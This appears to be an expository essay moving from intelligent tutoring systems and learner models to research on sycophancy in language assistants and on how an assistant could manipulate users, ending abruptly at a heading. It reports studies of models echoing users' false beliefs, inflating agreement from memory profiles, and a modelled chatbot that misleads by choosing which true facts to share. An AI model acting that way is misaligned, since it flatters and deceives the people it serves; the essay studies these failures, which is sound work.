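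The mastery threshold often had less influence in schools than on the Lisp students. High-school students spent only about 25 to 45 hours a year on the mathematics tutors, and they had to get through most of the course in that time. Corbett and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of problems for each section and moved students on when they reached it. At their main school site in Pittsburgh, on average, only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section. The rest stopped practising when they reached the maximum, although the learner model still influenced which problems they got. Students at neighbouring computers also helped each other, which may have helped them learn but made the tutor's estimates less valid.

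### Tutors who were told not to explain

Researchers can also test how much a model of the student matters by restricting what human tutors do. They did this in the circulatory-system experiment in which tutors missed nearly all their pupils' false ideas. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) compared how much the pupils learned.

Each of the 11 tutors taught a second pupil a week after the first. For this second session, the researchers told the tutors to avoid explanations and feedback, and to use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" Both sets of sessions lasted about 1.8 hours on average, and all the pupils read the same 86-sentence text.

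| Average for each pupil | Ordinary tutoring | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by the tutor | 621 | 178 |
| Explanations by the tutor | 327 | 7 |
| Feedback statements by the tutor | 94 | 44 |
| Statements by the pupil | 206 | 375 |
| Score on questions with answers in the text | 64% | 65% |
| Score on questions applying the material to health | 31% | 41% |

The tutors gave about 98% fewer explanations when they used prompting, yet their pupils' test scores did not differ significantly from those of pupils in ordinary tutoring. Eight of the 11 pupils in ordinary tutoring ended with the correct model of the circulation, as did seven of the 11 with prompting.

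The tutors' explanations did seem to help on some questions. In the ordinary sessions, nine tutors gave away the answers to some of the test questions, and their pupils earned 75% of the marks on those questions. The same tutors' prompted pupils earned 44%. Since the two groups' overall scores were similar, the prompted pupils must have done better on other questions. Chi and colleagues suggest that pupils may learn more from working out an answer than from hearing one.

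But tutors rarely explained things in response to what a pupil needed. They made 327 explanatory statements per session, while pupils asked an average of 14 questions. For about a third of the sentences in the text, the tutor started explaining as soon as the pupil turned to the page.

These results don't show that tutoring works without any adaptation. In the original counts, only 27% of the tutors' prompts were generic, although *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) describes the tutors as limited to generic prompts. The other 73% referred to the subject matter and often built on what the pupil had just said. One tutor, for example, asked, "And what would you expect to be passed back and forth?" To ask this, a tutor needs to know the correct account and remember the pupil's last remark, but doesn't need a lasting record of the pupil's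 misconceptions.

The experiment was also small, with 11 pupils in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The tutors had some practice before the prompting sessions. No group read the text without a tutor, so the experiment can't show how much of the learning came from tutoring of either kind.

### Feedback and its timing

The simplest feedback tells a student whether an answer is right. It requires an answer key but no learner model, and it still helps. Chi and colleagues summarise experiments with a Lisp tutor in which students who got feedback on their errors scored higher on a later test than students who got none. Immediate feedback halved the time students needed to reach the required standard, though they did not necessarily score higher on tests than students who got feedback later.

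More informative feedback can produce a larger gain. In the Lisp experiment described earlier, extra feedback about the underlying facts raised the average test score by ten percentage points, although both groups had reached the same estimated mastery.

Feedback can also make people do worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 results from many kinds of task, not only schoolwork. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A comment like "you forgot to borrow" is about the task, while "you're good at this" is about the student.

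A later meta-analysis of 435 education studies, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020) by Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie, found an average effect of 0.48. The effect was 0.24 for simple reward or punishment and 0.99 for feedback rich in information about the task and how to approach it. These figures come from different studies, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole difference. Rich feedback also isn't necessarily personal, since every student could get the same full explanation of how to borrow from zero.

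### How much help to give

A tutor that offers hints has to reveal enough to get the student unstuck while still leaving the student something to work out. Education researchers call this problem the assistance dilemma.

Corbett and colleagues ended their hint sequences differently in different settings. University students used the Lisp tutor without a teacher present, so the last hint had to give a step that would work. In high schools, the last hint often stopped short of the exact step so that students would ask their teacher instead of copying it. Teachers' training encouraged them to discuss the problem and not just supply the answer.

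Students can bypass even a carefully graded sequence of hints. Education Week (2011) reports researcher Ido Roll's finding that 82% of students who used a hint tool clicked through several hints to reach the answer without reading them. By the time they asked for help, most had given up on solving the problem. An earlier study in the same series found that students often guessed or hunted for answers when they felt frustrated or disliked the subject.

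A learner model could help with this dilemma. The tutor has reason to hold back if it estimates that a student has a 90% chance of getting the next step right, and to reveal more if the estimate is 20%. The tutor doesn't have to identify the student's false beliefs to do this, but it does have to distinguish a student who can't do the step from one who doesn't want to, and rapid clicks on the hint button could come from either.

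### Self's case for bypassing the problem

In 1990, John Self, an early researcher on learner models, published the paper *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*. He accepted that software could not build a complete and faithful model of a student's beliefs, but argued that a tutor could still be useful. He thought the tutor should ask students for information instead of guessing, and should not diagnose errors it couldn't treat. He also thought it should take students' beliefs seriously instead of labelling them as bugs, and act as a collaborator that can be wrong.

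Self's 1990 argument was about how much information a system needs to adapt to learners, and it did not oppose adaptation itself. In a later essay, *The defining characteristics of intelligent tutoring systems research*, Self wrote that these systems "care" about learners in the sense that they attempt to adapt to their needs.

A little algebra shows why the treatment matters so much. Suppose students in a class make one of two errors, and a proportion p of them make the more common one. A lesson aimed at a student's actual error raises their score by g, and a lesson aimed at the other error raises it by h. If everyone gets the lesson for the more common error, the average gain is pg + (1 − p)h. If a tutor diagnoses each student and picks the right lesson with probability q, the average gain is qg + (1 − q)h. Diagnosis therefore adds

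(q − p)(g − h).

Even accurate diagnosis adds nothing if g and h are equal. Sleeman and colleagues' result suggests that something close to this can happen in algebra, since a lesson that ignored the student's error worked as well as one that addressed it. Diagnosis does harm if the matching lesson works better but q is less than p. For example, if 80% of the class make the same error, a tutor that is right about 70% of students will teach worse than one that assumes everybody makes that error. The formula also leaves out the time diagnosis takes, which students could spend on practice.

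### Tutors that don't diagnose

The Carnegie Mellon tutors put part of this advice into practice. They reject a wrong step without explaining it, apart from a few simple confusions, such as typing the right number into the cell next to the correct one. Corbett and colleagues wanted students to have as much opportunity as possible to reason about the problem themselves. The design also fits the theory behind the tutors. As Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe it, students learn a skill from brief instruction followed by a lot of guided practice, which strengthens the correct knowledge. On this account, a tutor doesn't need to explain a faulty rule as long as the student learns the right one and uses it often enough.

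Constraint-based tutors go further and drop the requirement to follow each step. Stellan Ohlsson proposed the approach in 1992 to get around the difficulty of modelling learners. Designers write rules, called constraints, that every correct solution must satisfy. Each constraint has one condition that determines when it applies and another that must then hold.

For 2x + 5 = 17, one constraint might require any final value the student enters for x to make the two sides of the equation equal. A student who enters 10 violates it, because 2 × 10 + 5 is 25. The tutor can then display a message attached to the constraint, such as "Put your value back into the equation and check both sides." The message suits both the student who subtracted 2 from 12 and the student who added the 2 and the 5, so the tutor doesn't need to determine which error produced the answer.

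This saves the designers from listing every error, because an error that nobody anticipated will still break a constraint if the constraints are complete. Later designers extended the approach to long-term learner models, where a tutor can record which constraints each student tends to satisfy or break and use the record to choose problems. The record shows which principles a student has trouble with, but not what the student believes instead. The designers also need to know what makes a solution correct, which is much easier in algebra than in an argument about history.

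### When many people share a false belief

The best reply to Self is that some false beliefs are worth diagnosing because they are stable and many people hold them. A child who improvises a way to borrow from zero may do something else next week, so explaining why the first method was wrong may waste time. But a person who thinks antibiotics cure colds may believe it for decades.

Research on refutation texts provides a partial test. A refutation text states a common false belief, says that it is wrong and explains what is true. One might read, "Many people think antibiotics help with a cold. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria." An ordinary text would give only the facts about viruses and bacteria. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Aaron Kucera, pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants. Readers of refutation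 texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than control groups.

Here, addressing the false belief seemed to help more than a correct explanation alone, unlike in the algebra studies. A likely reason is that a reader can learn that viruses cause colds and still believe that antibiotics cure them, without noticing the conflict. The refutation puts the two ideas side by side. A student solving an equation is less likely to keep both ideas, because dividing by 2 replaces subtracting 2. But some of the gain may come simply from the refutation emphasising the point being tested.

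Showing students other people's mistakes can have a similar benefit. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) links worked solutions that contain a mistake, called erroneous examples, to better learning despite the confusion and frustration they cause.

But neither method needs a learner model. The writer of a refutation text has to know that a belief is common, and every reader gets the same text whether or not they hold it. When a belief is common, p in the formula above is high, and individual diagnosis adds the least. A reader who never believed that antibiotics work on colds loses only the few seconds it takes to read the refutation.

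Individual diagnosis could add most where people hold different false beliefs that persist and need different corrections. Human tutors leave plenty of room for improvement here. Chi and colleagues describe one physics student who had seven misconceptions, such as confusing mass with weight. Only two were gone by the end of the tutoring. In one problem, the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor ignored it five times. But unusual beliefs are the hardest to diagnose, because records contain few examples of them and a given wrong answer is more likely to have another cause.

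Even when two people need different corrections, giving both corrections to each person may take less work than finding out who needs which. An assistant that can't tell whether its user is wrong about colds or about antibiotics can state both facts in one sentence, as the refutation text does.

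## Would modelling a user's beliefs make an assistant echo them less?

Modelling a user's beliefs probably wouldn't, by itself, make an assistant echo them less. A record of those beliefs could help the assistant detect conflicts with the facts, but assistants already form implicit models of their users, and several experiments link those models to more agreement. Nobody seems to have tested the obvious design, in which an assistant keeps a written list of its user's beliefs separate from its own estimate of what is true. The available evidence comes from related mechanisms, such as written guesses about what users want, stored user profiles, and the signals inside a network that represent a user's opinion.

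The algebra tutor never accepts x = 10 as correct, because the student's answers can't change its rules. But a language model receives the user's opinion in the same text as the question, and both influence the answer.

### The case for a separate record

Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold. How many days should I take them for?" An assistant could answer the question about days and so accept the mistake without ever stating it. The argument for a user-belief model is that the assistant could instead do four things:

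- store "the user believes antibiotics cure colds" without treating the claim as true;
- estimate for itself whether antibiotics cure colds;
- compare the two and detect the conflict;
- correct the user, because its policy is to correct errors that affect the reply.

Some evidence suggests that a network can represent a user's opinion separately from its own answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They tested the models on science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)".

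A language model processes text in a series of layers. Chen and colleagues copied the internal activity at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see whether the right answer came back. In the 32-layer Llama model, copying began to restore the answer at around layer 12. For comparison, they made the model change its letter without any opinion, by swapping the labels on two options. Copying had almost no effect on that change before layer 17. The network therefore registers the user's opinion several layers before it retrieves an answer.

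A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the user's opinion. Disabling a few of them in Llama removed most of the echoing and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named the wrong answer or only described it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

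The wording of a record might also reduce echoing. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared first-person opinions ("I believe") with third-person ones ("they believe") in seven small models. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average with the first-person opinions. An entry that begins "the user believes" is in the third person, so it might influence the answer less than the user's own words do. But the third-person opinions in this experiment belonged to someone other than the user, and a real assistant would receive both the entry and the user's original message.

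### The assistant's own estimate may not be independent

The argument also requires an estimate of the truth that the user's opinion has not affected, but in the same experiments, Chen and colleagues found that once the network registers the opinion, it biases the retrieval of the answer. If an assistant reads the user's message and then fills in two columns, "what the user believes" and "what is true", the opinion may already have changed the second. If so, the columns would agree and the assistant would have no conflict to detect.

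Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. At each layer of a Llama model, they calculated which answer the model would give if it stopped there. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model developed a preference for the right answer in the middle and later layers. When the user gave a wrong opinion, that preference never became strong, and by about layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer. On average, the seven models agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time. That figure overstates how often an opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one, because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

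Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop an assistant from echoing a user's false beliefs. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, reasoning made correct answers less likely to become uncertain when the user stated a false belief. But it also made uncertain answers more likely to change to the user's wrong answer. An assistant that reasons may therefore be especially likely to adopt the user's answer when it doesn't know the correct one.

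Developers could get a more independent answer by asking the question again without the user's opinion. A separate copy of the assistant would receive only "Do antibiotics cure colds?", and the main assistant would compare the copy's reply with the user's belief. This seems promising, but most of the protection against echoing would come from leaving out the opinion. The record of the user's beliefs would mainly help the assistant decide what to correct and how to phrase it.

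Users can also challenge an answer without stating a belief of their own. When a user asks "Are you sure?", models often drop a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads was responsible, with only four of the top ten in common. Several of these heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. A record could note that the user has doubts, but it would contain no rival claim to check against the facts.

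### Assistants already estimate what users want

The more serious objection is that assistants already have user models, and these seem to contribute to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues, who scored the user with the Laura Bush question, studied this in the most detail. They used personal advice questions, accounts of conflicts, and posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also used trivia questions with a user's guess attached, patients' questions containing false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations.

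In one version of the study, a model had to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user before it replied. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions for advice and conflict questions, while the common phrases for ordinary conversations were mostly about creative writing.

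In the other version, models scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine traits. Seven concern what the user is seeking:

- emotional support;
- companionship;
- a sense of belonging;
- information;
- practical help;
- validation;
- objectivity.

The other two are whether the user is right and whether the user has more information about the situation than the model has. None of the nine records what the user believes.

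Three people rated the users in 90 prompts on the same traits. The largest models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters) matched the raters' judgements with an AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.90 for emotional support but only 0.66 to 0.70 for whether the user was right, the trait closest to a judgement about beliefs. The raters saw only the text, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a model was right about the user.

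Writing the scores down before replying could make a model's reply more socially sycophantic than a direct reply. Models that scored a user higher for seeking emotional support gave more emotional validation (a correlation of 0.62), and those that scored a user as more likely to be right were more likely to accept the user's framing (0.47).

Cheng and colleagues also tested something close to a persistent record. In simulated 20-turn conversations with a suggestible user, the models' scores for emotional support, companionship and belonging rose steadily. The scores rose more sharply when earlier ones stayed in the conversation history. This part of the study tracked the scores and not the replies, but it suggests that an assistant could treat its own earlier guesses about a user as evidence for new ones.

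### Changing the estimates inside the network

These correlations could arise because some prompts invite both a high score and a sympathetic reply. To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a trait score from a network's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt at one layer, the probe's prediction is

v · h + b,

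where v gives a weight to each number in h and b is a constant. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average.

The weights in v also define a direction inside the network. While the model wrote its reply, the researchers replaced h with h + αv, which they called steering. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. They judged the replies on three forms of social sycophancy.

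| Form of sycophancy | Strengthening "wants support or validation", "is right" or "knows more" | Strengthening "wants information" or "wants practical help" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Rose | Fell |
| Hedging instead of giving a clear view | Rose | No significant change |
| Accepting the user's framing | No clear overall change | Fell slightly |

Steering lowered social sycophancy and did little damage to the replies. Their scores from a separate quality model fell by at most about 10% over the range tested. Steering directly against sycophancy lowered the scores by more than 50% in the worst case. Strengthening one trait, "wants objectivity", increased hedging, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

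Factual sycophancy barely changed, with small and inconsistent effects on the trivia and cancer questions. Strengthening the assumption that the user "knows more than the model" reduced accuracy on some trivia questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing an assumption about a user can't give the model medical knowledge it lacks, and that errors in the automatic scoring of the trivia answers may have hidden some effects.

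The study also gives a reason to distrust a written user model. When the researchers asked the models to write down their scores again after steering, the scores shifted as expected for 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama model and 15 of 36 on the smaller one. A model's written description of its user can therefore fail to reflect a change that affects its replies. Cheng and colleagues warn that the probes might detect features of the user's language, such as an emotional tone, rather than an assumption about the user.

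All of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The results are also weak evidence about a record of what users believe, because they mainly concern what users want. They do suggest that a more accurate user model could help reduce social sycophancy. When a question hinted at a wish for reassurance, people expected emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time if it went to another person, but 58% of the time if it went to an AI. The models gave high scores for seeking validation regardless, so they probably overestimated how many users wanted it.

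### Stored profiles and more agreement

Many assistants already model their users explicitly with a memory profile, a summary of earlier conversations that the system adds to new ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how such profiles affect sycophancy, using conversations from 38 American college students who sent a chatbot 90 queries each, on average, over two weeks.

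The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
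|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile had a much larger effect than the full history in three of the five models, even though it came from the same conversations. But the researchers added the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect that this instruction influenced the models more than the information did. GPT 5.1, the newest model, did not agree more when it was given a profile.

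Other results also suggest that knowledge of the user wasn't the main cause. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two models the students rated, there was no significant relation between how accurately a model described a student's personality and how often it took the student's side.

Jain and colleagues found a different result for political explanations. They asked two models to explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. A student's history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model could infer a student's politics from the history, the more its explanations matched those politics. Explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood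 the student's politics very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all.

Here, a more accurate user model went with more echoing, the opposite of what we would expect if modelling beliefs reduced it. But an explanation can match someone's politics without containing anything false. Under the test that Li and colleagues proposed, such an explanation would be sycophantic only if matching the person's politics made it a worse guide to the truth.

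### Separating profiles from conversation history

In a larger experiment at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that called for some challenge or qualification. They gave these messages to 14 models under 13 combinations of profile and conversation history.

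| What came before the user's message | Change in unjustified agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 |

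The matching profile raised unjustified agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A different user's profile made little difference, so the effect wasn't just a response to extra text. One possible reason for the increase is that the researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person, and a claim may look more plausible next to a description of someone who would make it.

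The effect of the profile shrank when about 32,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) separated it from the message. A designer who wants to limit echoing could therefore experiment with where the profile appears and leave it out of factual questions. But the people in the study were invented, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke agreement. The figures measure how sensitive these models are to a profile, not how often real users get bad answers because of one.

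Neither study tested a list of beliefs marked as possibly false. A profile might record that a user distrusts doctors and prefers natural remedies, but not whether the distrust is reasonable. Pairing that belief with the evidence against it might have a different effect.

### Why suppressing echoing has a cost

Factual sycophancy may come less from trying to please users than from how models use any new information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a claim that a wrong answer was right and varied who made the claim.

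The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed it somewhat more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

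Models followed the user's false belief about as often when they were told that only an independent grader would see the reply. If they had been trying to please the user, this should have reduced the echoing. This may also explain why, in the work of Cheng and colleagues, changing assumptions about what users want reduced social sycophancy but had little effect on factual sycophancy.

However, an assistant should sometimes change its answer. In another comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half the suggestions would have corrected a mistake by the model. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. That makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to the user tended to make models adopt fewer suggestions from both users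 and credible sources.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause in two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then echoed users less, even with new questions and phrasings, and their general abilities stayed largely intact. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when these would have corrected a mistake.

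The overlap is only partial. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. It may therefore be possible to reduce echoing without making a model stubborn, but nobody can assume that an intervention has done so. For instance, after disabling heads, Chen and colleagues reported the model's accuracy when it was given a wrong opinion and when it was given none, but neither figure shows whether it could still accept a correct opinion.

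### The policy can change without the user model

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors* that the same assumption about a user doesn't always lead to agreement. They trained copies of one model on invented documents about why people use AI. One copy's documents described users as mostly wanting to exploit others, while the other copies' documents described them as helpful, ambitious or purely practical.

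The copy trained on exploitative users was the least sycophantic on all three social measures, even though it was more likely to assume that people wanted validation and less likely to assume they wanted objectivity. Based on the results of Cheng and colleagues, those assumptions should have made it more sycophantic. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Suspicion of users can therefore lower an assistant's sycophancy score, but it would also make the assistant much worse.

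Training rewards can also change how a model responds. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one version of a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the emphasised value in all 20 cases. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

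Developers have reduced sycophancy between releases, but each release changes many things at once, so it is unclear which change helped. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, while discouraging, dismissive or moralising "wet blanket" replies became slightly more common. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions. Both results can be true because the comparison included good suggestions and did not test Sonnet 4.6.

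### What an explicit model could fix

A written record seems most useful for beliefs that users imply in passing. A user who mentions taking antibiotics for a cold might ask ten messages later which foods to avoid while taking them. An assistant with the entry "believes antibiotics cure colds; probably false; not yet corrected" would have a reminder to correct the mistake. Without the entry, it might take the belief for granted.

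A record could also help an assistant avoid counting the same opinion several times. Shapira and colleagues point to Bayes' theorem as an ideal standard for how far a claim should move a belief. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds that X is true = old odds × (chance the user would say X if it were true ÷ chance the user would say X if it were false).

Suppose an assistant gives X a 5% chance of being true, and users are three times as likely to assert X if it is true than if it is false. One assertion should raise the estimate to about 14%, which is still far too low for the assistant to agree. But if the user repeats the claim twice without giving a reason, and the assistant counts each repetition as new evidence, the estimate reaches 59%. A record of when the user first stated the belief, and on what grounds, would let the assistant count it once. It would also show when the user has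 added something new, such as a test result, that deserves more weight.

Other causes of echoing would remain. A record can't supply facts that the assistant doesn't know, and it adds little when the user's opinion has already biased the assistant's own estimate. It would also do little for the user who shouted at the doctor, because the assistant could store "believes the outburst was fair" but would have no agreed answer to compare it with. In such cases, estimating what the user wants may be more useful than estimating what they believe, provided the assistant doesn't assume that everyone wants reassurance.

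### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would give the same assistant the same questions with and without a record of the user's beliefs. It would also vary whether the assistant has an instruction to correct false beliefs, because a record and a new policy introduced together could not be told apart. That gives four versions:

| | No instruction to correct | Instruction to correct |
|---|---|---|
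| No record | Ordinary assistant | Effect of the policy alone |
| Record of the user's beliefs | Effect of the record alone | Effect of both together |

Two more versions would help show what caused any difference. One would get unrelated text of the same length as the record, since Jain and colleagues found that even irrelevant conversations can change how often a model agrees. The other would answer each question before seeing the user's opinion. If it did as well as the version with both a record and an instruction, the record would not be needed to reduce echoing, though it might still improve the explanation.

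A test for sycophancy should measure whether a user's stated belief changes the assistant's answer, not just whether the assistant agrees with the user. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses matched prompts to compare a model's answer when the user states a belief with its answer to the same question when the user doesn't. This way, an assistant that would have given the user's answer anyway doesn't count as sycophantic.

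In half the questions, the user should be wrong, and in the other half, the user should correctly point out the assistant's mistake. Suppose the record cuts the assistant's adoption of false claims from 30% to 25%. If its adoption of valid corrections stays at 90%, the record has made it better at telling valid corrections from false claims. If its adoption of valid corrections falls to 80%, it may just have become harder to persuade. About 1,250 questions with a mistaken user per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%, even if each version answered different questions.

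The researchers should also put some errors in the record, because a record that works only when every entry is right would be of little use outside the experiment. Human tutors missed most of their pupils' false ideas, and an assistant will sometimes store a belief that its user never held.

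## Could the same model be used to manipulate the user?

Yes, a user-belief model could help an assistant exploit a user's mistakes as well as correct them. But an assistant can do much of the same harm using only the user's latest message, so leaving out the user-belief model would not prevent that harm. In most experiments, giving an AI personal information has made it only slightly more persuasive on average, if at all. But a small average effect doesn't rule out harm to a small group. In one set of simulations, AI models learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies.

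### Telling teaching from manipulation

Manipulation is hidden influence that changes beliefs or choices by bypassing a person's reasoning. Teaching changes beliefs too, and a good teacher uses knowledge of the student to do it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the process each uses. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and reasons to weigh, while manipulation bypasses that weighing by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails or happens to do them good. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on results. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

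Either standard is hard to apply to a single reply, so more specific tests help. One test is whether the assistant has declared its aim. A student knows that an algebra tutor is trying to change how they solve equations, but a user may not know that an assistant earns a commission on the cold remedy it recommends. Declaring an aim doesn't rule out manipulation, though, because a salesperson can say they want a sale and then frighten the customer into buying. Some undeclared aims are also harmless. IDebuggy chose subtraction problems to tell apart the possible bugs in a student's procedure, and not knowing this didn't harm the student.

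In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case by giving some chatbots secret aims that were good for the user, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. They treat whether influence is manipulative as a separate question from whether it is wrong, which seems sensible because people disagree about well-meant deception.

An assistant that says only true things can still manipulate a user. For example, it could describe a real allergic reaction to a user who is nervous about vaccines and leave out how rare such reactions are. Good teaching also sometimes contains falsehoods. Teachers show students worked solutions with deliberate mistakes, and introductory physics lessons ignore air resistance.

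We might instead test for manipulation by asking whether the person can check the reasons they are given. This works well for 2x + 5 = 17, where a student can put the answer back into the equation. It works less well when there are too many reasons to check. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, so hardly anyone could have checked every claim. The test would also wrongly count some ordinary teaching as manipulation, such as telling a nine-year-old that viruses cause colds, which the child can't check.

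The most useful test is whether the person would endorse the result if they learned how the assistant produced it. A student who learns that a tutor chose 283 − 119 to expose a bug will probably not mind, but the user who learns about the commission may well object. However, successful influence can change the judgement that the test relies on. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that it is sentient, that person may approve of everything it did. The person therefore needs to learn what the assistant left out as well as how it chose what to say. This is rarely possible outside a mathematical model, in which we know all the facts.

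### A chatbot that chooses its facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who asks a chatbot about a question with two possible answers. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, which is the true answer in the model, or dangerous. The user starts with 50% confidence in each answer and updates by Bayes' theorem. Each round has four steps:

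- The user voices an opinion. A user with 70% confidence that vaccines are dangerous has a 70% chance of voicing that view.
- The chatbot privately receives two relevant facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of one child's reaction to a flu shot.
- The chatbot chooses one thing to tell the user.
- The user updates their confidence.

Each fact is a weak clue. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to "safe" and a 2/5 chance of pointing to "dangerous". If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. An impartial chatbot reports one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever most increases the user's confidence in the view they have just voiced. It may be free to invent facts or limited to the two true ones.

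Suppose the user says that vaccines seem dangerous, and the chatbot has two facts it could report, each with a 40% chance of being misleading. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can report one whenever at least one of the two is misleading. The chance that neither is misleading is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, so it misleads the user the other 16/25, or 64%, of the time without saying anything false.

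If the user says that vaccines seem safe, the same chatbot reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 2/5 × 2/5 = 16% of the time. An undecided user voices each view equally often, so they see a misleading fact in 40% of rounds on average, exactly as with an impartial chatbot. The trouble starts when the user leans one way. If b is their confidence in the false view, the chance that the next fact is misleading is

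0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b.

This exceeds one half when b is above about 0.71. The user is then more likely to see misleading facts than accurate ones, and each misleading fact makes them more likely to voice the false view again. A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies their odds on the false view by 1.5 after each misleading fact and divides them by 1.5 after each accurate one. Three misleading facts in a row at the start would raise their belief in the false view from 50% to 77%.

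### False and truthful chatbots, naive and warned users

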